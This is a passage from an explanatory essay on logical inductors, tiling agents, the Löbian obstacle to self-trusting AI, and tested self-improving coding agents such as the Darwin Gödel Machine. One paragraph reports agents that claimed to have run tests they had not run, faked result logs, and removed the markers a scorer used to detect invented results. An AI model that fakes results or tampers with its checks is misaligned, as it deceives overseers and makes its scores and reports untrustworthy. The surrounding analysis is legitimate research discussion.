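3. Traders buy and sell shares. A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for day n in an amount of time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The number of shares it trades has to vary continuously with the prices.
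4. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" covers every assignment of true and false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Traders can correct the prices without knowing what the sentences are about. If a share of φ and a share of ¬φ together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both for a sure profit of 10 cents. Any inductor has to stop offering such bargains, and Garrabrant and colleagues derive all its other good properties from the same criterion. For example, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the inductor eventually gives each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7.

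The construction of an inductor combines all the traders into one, giving each a limited budget and less weight the further down the list it comes. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so its total gains never exceed a dollar. Such prices exist because the traders respond continuously to prices. Otherwise, a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price of 50 cents or more. A continuous trader has to pass through a price at which it does neither. If a new version of the 30% sentence comes up each day, the inductor's prices for it approach 30%. This matches the answer from 2013, but now a program can compute the prices.

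### Confidence that no contradiction will turn up

Let T be a consistent formal system, and let Con(T, k) be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in T has k or fewer symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, an inductor that learns from T's theorems has

Pₙ(Con(T, f(n))) → 1 as n grows.

The function f can grow so fast that nobody could ever check all the proofs it covers. Even so, by day n the inductor is nearly sure that none of them leads to a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to the general statement that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

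This is compatible with Gödel's second theorem. For any particular k, T can prove Con(T, k) by checking the finite list of proofs with up to k symbols. The inductor reaches the same conclusion long before anyone could finish checking the list. T cannot prove that Con(T, k) holds for every k, and the inductor never becomes certain that it does.

An inductor that learns from PA also becomes confident about stronger systems, such as ZFC, if they are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner would do the same if it presumed every system consistent until someone found a contradiction. Unlike such a reasoner, an inductor given an efficient way of listing inconsistent systems learns to reject them without waiting for each contradiction to appear. But a consistent system can still prove falsehoods, as PA does with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, so a parent needs more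 than consistency from a successor's axioms.

### The self-trust theorem

Trust in one's later beliefs is closer to what a parent needs. For each day n, choose a later day f(n) that is not too hard to calculate, a sentence φₙ, a threshold pₙ and a small margin δₙ. Efficient programs have to generate the sentences and margins, and the thresholds can also depend on the market's prices. Let cₙ measure whether the inductor will be confident on the later day. It is 0 if P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, it is 1 if that probability exceeds pₙ by at least δₙ, and it rises in a straight line in between. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) for a quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not. The theorem is:

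lim inf [Eₙ(1(φₙ) · cₙ) − pₙ · Eₙ(cₙ)] ≥ 0 as n → ∞.

Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, its current probability for φ under that supposition is at least about 95%, even if it otherwise thinks φ is unlikely. It doesn't need to know what would change its mind, so this kind of trust respects the Vingean principle.

cₙ must rise gradually for the theorem to hold. Let φₙ be equivalent to "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the inductor supposes that the later probability is exactly 50%, then the sentence is false, so the inductor should reject it and not defer to its later self. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would fail for sentences like this. The inductor trusts its later beliefs but can still spot the paradoxical cases where they will be wrong.

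Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the inductor never proves "if I come to believe φ, then φ is true". Garrabrant and colleagues prove from outside the inductor that its expectations approach a certain pattern, and those expectations always leave room for error. According to the page *Löb's theorem* on the forum LessWrong, the Löbian obstacle was a major focus for MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after this work.

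But the guarantee holds only in the limit. An inductor can be badly wrong any finite number of times, and the decision to build a successor might be one of them. There isn't even a computable bound on how long an inductor takes to become confident of a theorem. With such a bound, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable, which Turing and Church showed in 1936 to be impossible. The program would search for a proof while also checking, for stricter and stricter standards of confidence, whether the inductor's probability for the sentence met each standard by its deadline. The inequality also gives no protection in cases that become ever less likely, because if Eₙ(cₙ) shrinks to zero, the inequality holds whatever the inductor believes about those cases.

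Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use, and they describe its running time as "abysmal". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can carry out but has inspired useful methods. The algorithm doesn't choose actions or decide which questions to consider. The later version that it trusts is the same algorithm after more computation, not a new agent with a different design.

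### From trusting beliefs to approving a successor

In *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport turn from beliefs to decisions. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. An agent tiles, in this sense, if it does not strictly prefer to modify its own later choices.

Ordinary agents that maximise expected utility can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so the agent would want to rewrite itself to pay on heads. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009,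 has no such incentive, because it chooses the act it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

One version of the theory chooses a complete policy at the start, with an act for every possible observation. If only outward behaviour affects utility, this version tiles almost trivially, because for every policy that involves self-modification there is another that behaves the same without it. Demski finds this unsatisfying, since a single calculation settles everything and no self has to trust another. The more realistic version chooses each act when the time comes. For that version, the main theorem needs five assumptions:

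- **Limited self-modification.** A modification fixes the agent's act in exactly one other situation, and that act can't be a further modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a later act is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly now and then choosing that act freely.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it may not know which act the rule will select.
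- **Action coordination.** The later act that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best combination of acts.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later act belongs to the best combination" as from the best combination it can name.

The proof starts from fairness, which implies that a modification is worth the same as some pair of free acts, and so no more than the best pair. Faith in joint argmax implies that the best pair is worth no more than the best present act followed by whichever later act belongs to the best combination. Action coordination and knowledge of the procedure imply that the agent will choose that later act anyway, so the modification gains nothing.

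These assumptions already contain part of the conclusion, because they exclude cases in which an agent could gain by modifying itself. Action coordination excludes cases like the following. An agent presses a green or red button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red, and a modification that forced green could help. Faith in joint argmax is a stronger demand. Suppose an agent estimates that later act A is worth 10 and B is worth nothing, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its later calculation will favour B by mistake. Leaving the choice open is worth 9 and forcing A is worth 10, so the agent modifies itself, which the assumption rules out. Demski compares the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know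 the move, and calls it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

Together, the last two assumptions nearly amount to saying that the later self will choose as well as the present self could choose for it. The theorem adds that an agent can draw the conclusion from its decision rule alone, without predicting the act. The theorem is also more about stability than improvement, because the modifications in this model force particular acts and can't make the agent faster or better informed. It therefore does not show that the agent would accept a better successor.

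Logical induction might supply the missing trust, since an inductor would expect that if a later calculation favours B, B is probably better. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent's policy also has to depend on the inductor's whole belief state, but a description of that state is too long for the inductor to assign it a probability at the time. Demski outlines possible repairs and conjectures that they will lead to a better tiling theorem.

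A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces perfect faith with approximate faith. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is too low by at most ε, then it prefers a modification by at most ε. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and tests hypotheses that promise rewards. As the agent learns, its average preference for modifying itself tends to zero. The average would still tend to zero if the agent strongly preferred to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, since there are only 20 such rounds in the first million. But a single irreversible rewrite could be enough to end the sequence.

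The follow-up's first version also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. That assumption is unnecessary if the agent commits to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, though ever more rarely. This is a poor rule where some acts are catastrophic, because the agent must try every act except the self-modifications. Even then, the result covers only modifications that fix a single choice while the agent keeps the same inductor. Extending it to a successor with its own inductor remains an open problem.

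## Whether the theorems bind real systems

Developers have built self-rewriting AI without waiting for a tiling theorem. There are roughly three views on whether Gödel's and Löb's theorems matter to such systems: that they limit what any machine can become, that they complicate the design of machines that rely on proof, or that they are irrelevant in practice.

### A ceiling on all machines

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem puts human minds above machines. The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in 1989. In outline:

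1. Suppose a machine could do all the mathematics that a human mathematician can. The statements it proves would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, there is a sentence G that F does not prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't.

Penrose infers that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can reproduce. According to the biographical article *Alan Turing*, people disagree widely about whether the mind sees the truth of a Gödel sentence.

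The standard reply is that line 3 requires the mathematician to know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if F is consistent, then G", which F can also prove. F's consistency is harder to establish than PA's because F contains everything the mathematician could ever prove. Nobody has written such a system down, and humans can't establish the consistency of their own reasoning any more than F can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, calls Penrose's conclusion incorrect and says that most experts agree.

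If the argument held, it would limit what self-improvement could achieve. Every program that a program writes is still a program, so no number of rewrites would give an AI the mathematician's insight. But an AI that could never see the truth of certain Gödel sentences might still design chips and learning algorithms better than people do, which would be enough for self-improvement to continue. It might also build hardware that uses whatever physics Penrose thinks gives people that insight.

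In a 2009 dispute on the SL4 mailing list about a different supposed limit, John Clark thought that the halting problem would trap a mind with fixed goals, because it could pursue a hopeless task forever without knowing it was hopeless. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied that the halting problem is undecidable only for computers with infinite memory. A real computer with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ memory states for each state of its processor. If it takes no outside input, it must eventually either halt or repeat a state, and once it repeats a state it will loop forever.

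That settles the question in principle, but one kilobyte of memory already has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Powell conceded that the method is hopeless for whole programs, but thought it would work on small functions, each using a few megabytes of memory and having perhaps a trillion states. That estimate is far too low, because just 40 bits of memory have about a trillion states. Powell squared the number of bits instead of raising 2 to that power.

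Powell's other, better reply to Clark is that a program can notice that it isn't making progress and try something else, whether or not anyone can prove that it would have run forever. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (2006) likewise pointed out that a program can examine its own code and find many of its bugs, including the simpler infinite loops, and that neither Turing's results nor Gödel's rule this out. Löb's theorem still applies to systems with finite memory, however, because there are versions of it for proofs of limited length.

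### How to approve a new proof verifier

Yudkowsky raised the Löbian problem on the same mailing list in October 2004, in a thread called "A difficulty with AI reflectivity". He argued that to replace its proof verifier, a Gödel machine has to prove that if the new verifier accepts a statement P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the machine can't prove this in general, even for a verifier that accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one.

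Two replies suggested that the machine could prove something weaker. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the condition "either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted P". Wei Dai proposed that the new prover should prove exactly the same theorems as the old one, only faster. Löb's theorem blocks neither condition, because a machine can compare two checking procedures without proving that the statements they accept are true.

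But a faster machine is not always a better one. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a machine whose starting program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock. Doubling the program's speed doubles the number of shocks. To count a faster prover as an improvement, the machine has to assume that the prover works, and that assumption causes the trouble.

Yudkowsky sketched a repair in which the machine judges changes to its verifier by a separate test. A new verifier would only have to accept only what the old one would accept, while every other rewrite would still have to raise expected utility. The machine would then have parts it couldn't rewrite, so it would no longer be fully self-modifying, as Schmidhuber had claimed it was. Dai thought that a careful choice of axioms could achieve the same thing without changing the design, and Yudkowsky wanted to see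 those axioms.

Dai's proposal lets a machine speed up its existing verifier but not adopt a better standard of proof. Yudkowsky cared more about how an AI could weigh classical mathematics against a version without the law of excluded middle, and thought the Gödel machine only illustrated that deeper problem. When Dai conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements, Goertzel called this a limitation of building AI on theorem proving. He suggested that a system that tolerates contradictions could reach ideas its axioms don't imply, at some risk. Yudkowsky replied that an inconsistent system may be able to prove everything, which is useless unless it tends to prove true things first.

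The question came up again on the forum LessWrong on 27 November 2011, in a post titled "AI reflection problem" that no longer shows its author's name (LessWrong, 2011). The author hoped to avoid Löb's theorem by having the parent trust individual proofs, accepting that if t is a proof of P, then P. But a parent also has to trust proofs it hasn't seen, which requires "for every t, if t is a proof of P, then P", the statement that Löb's theorem rules out. After commenters found mistakes in several versions, the author replaced the solution with a description of the problem.

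One commenter suggested that the machine never rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs, and improve only the part that acts on the world. It could then find many easy speed-ups without having to trust a new verifier. The problem of trust returns if the part that acts also starts to rewrite itself on the basis of proofs.

"Clarification of AI Reflection Problem", a follow-up that LessWrong attributes to Paul Christiano and dates 10 December 2011, considers a Gödel machine that could switch to a faster proof checker. The new machine would have time to examine more possible rewrites, so the old machine would need to prove that none of the rewrites the new one might accept would do harm. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can generally prove this only if it can prove directly that those rewrites are improvements. In that case, the old machine might as well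 do without the proof search and commit to adopting such a rewrite once it has exhausted all the others.

Christiano concluded that a Gödel machine would need some justification other than the obvious one to rewrite itself, not that it would never do so. He also allowed that people might build safe AI without solving this problem, by accepting weaker reasons for each change.

### Does learning need proof?

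Others thought the problem arose only because Yudkowsky was asking for proof. In the 2004 thread, Michael Roy Ames observed that humans accept a reasonable amount of doubt and move on. He thought designers could set the permitted doubt as low as they liked, and the AI could test its ideas against the real world, as scientists do.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning at Stanford, made a more detailed case in 2013. He argued that almost any form of learning is already a kind of self-modification, and that learning programs modify themselves all the time without proving that the changes are safe. Human reasoning doesn't seem to come close to running into the Löbian obstacle either. Where proof is useful, engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program, because they can choose programs that are easy to analyse. A self-improving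 AI could choose its successors in the same way.

In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser 2013), Fallenstein replied that a self-improving AI might rewrite itself billions of times. If each of a billion rewrites had a one in 100 billion chance of changing the AI's goals, the goals would have a 99% chance of surviving them all. Testing can't easily establish a risk that low, because 95% confidence would require about 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

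Steinhardt's answer was that the risks don't have to be independent. Suppose a number X measures how close the AI is to catastrophe, from 0 (safe) to 1 (catastrophe). Let the AI make a change only if the expected value of X afterwards is no higher than X is now:

E[Xₙ₊₁ | everything known at step n] ≤ Xₙ.

Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale. The probability that X ever reaches 1 is then at most its starting value. If X starts at 0.01, the total risk is at most 1% however many changes the AI makes, even though each change carries some risk. Another participant in the discussion noted that shrinking risks can also add up to a small total. For example, risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to just over 1.1%.

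The mathematics is correct, but it provides no way to find X or to check that a change won't raise it. Fallenstein thought it mostly restated the goal. The AI would still need extreme confidence in most of its changes, and to know how a rewrite would turn out once it had become far more capable, which nobody can simulate in advance. Engineers' usual proofs don't help much either, because they analyze what a particular program does, while the parent has to approve a successor whose designs it may not understand.

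In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky used sampling to explain the objection to testing. He argued that a thousand successes are good evidence about the next trial if every trial is an independent draw from the same barrel, but that 10,000 runs in simulation and one in the real world are not draws from the same barrel. His example was the human brain, which was tested over a very long period of evolution, but not on high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt replied that people "don't go that haywire", because no single part of the brain makes its decisions alone.

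The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a vision system trained by statistical learning would make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was willing to use one, and objected only to statistical methods controlling how the AI rewrites itself. Steinhardt objected to relying entirely on theorem proving, and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, answered that even for a Mars rover's software, engineers combine proofs with tests and backup hardware.

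Fallenstein makes a good case that a very long series of goal-changing rewrites needs more confidence than ordinary testing gives, but the case that proof can supply that confidence is weaker. A proof about an AI's code covers only what someone has stated formally, and nobody has a formal definition of a good outcome. Fallenstein accepted that a real AI would not literally prove that its actions lead to good outcomes, and "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" similarly describes its model as far from a realistic AI. The argument also depends on the number of risky changes, because an AI that changes its goals or its verifier ten times can tolerate much more risk per change than one that does so a billion times.

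### Self-improvement by testing

The AI that companies have since built draws little on either side's theories of self-reference. As Aaronson notes, current systems outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, yet nobody had to build self-reference into their neural networks, hardware or training. The systems can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss almost anything. A commenter objected that companies use models to supervise the training of other models, and that this is at least a limited kind of introspection, though from outside.

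Aaronson's remark counts strongly against the idea that designers must solve the puzzles of self-reference before building a capable AI. It is less relevant to Yudkowsky's question, because a system can be very capable without having good grounds to trust its successor.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the Gödel machine's aim of rewriting its own code but replaced proof with testing. Their *Darwin Gödel Machine* maintains an archive of coding agents. Each agent is a program that gives a language model instructions and tools, and the first could do little more than run commands and edit files. The system then repeats three steps:

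1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model studies the parent's failures and suggests a change, and the parent edits its own code to make it.
3. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For example, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and began to produce several solutions and choose among them. The underlying language model stayed fixed, so the system improved only the code around it.

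Two comparison runs help explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents couldn't use their gains to make further improvements. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version. Both ended with lower scores than the full system. The first comparison is evidence of recursive self-improvement even in Yampolskiy's strict sense, though on a small scale. The second suggests that a gate can be too strict, since some of the changes that led to the best agent had lowered the score. A Gödel machine would have needed a proof that such a change would lead to improvement later.

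Testing also let some agents cheat. Some claimed to have run tests they hadn't, and faked logs of the results. When the researchers tried to stop this by scoring agents on how rarely they invented results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect the problem. A proof checker would reject a fake log, but it would accept a valid proof that a change raises a badly chosen score. Moser and colleagues showed that, even without cheating, scores on a benchmark with a time limit can diverge from the ability it is meant to measure.

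The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, comes closer to the original theory. An agent's own score predicted its descendants' performance poorly, so this system chooses which agents to develop by estimating how well their whole line of descendants will perform. In Schmidhuber's target theorem, the value of a rewrite also depends on everything that follows from it. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true value of each line could act as a Gödel machine would, but their system has to estimate that value from test results. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it raised the score from 40% to 56.7% using 517 hours of processor time, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% using 1,231 hours. The final scores differ by only two tasks, so the reduction in processor time is the more convincing result.

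AI has also become much better at the work of improving AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the length of task models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person takes, and its tasks are largely software. It also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Such improvement can continue without any proof that the next model is better, so neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's prevents it. AI can now also write difficult proofs. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until then a central conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and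 that the refutation came with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean. Better proof-writing makes proof-based gates more practical. It weakens Schmidhuber's worry that useful proofs would take too long to find, and it supports Fallenstein's expectation that future AI could do the laborious work of verifying its own code. It doesn't help with useful changes that have no proof, or with stating formally what counts as an improvement. It also doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, which concerns proofs that a parent system never checks.
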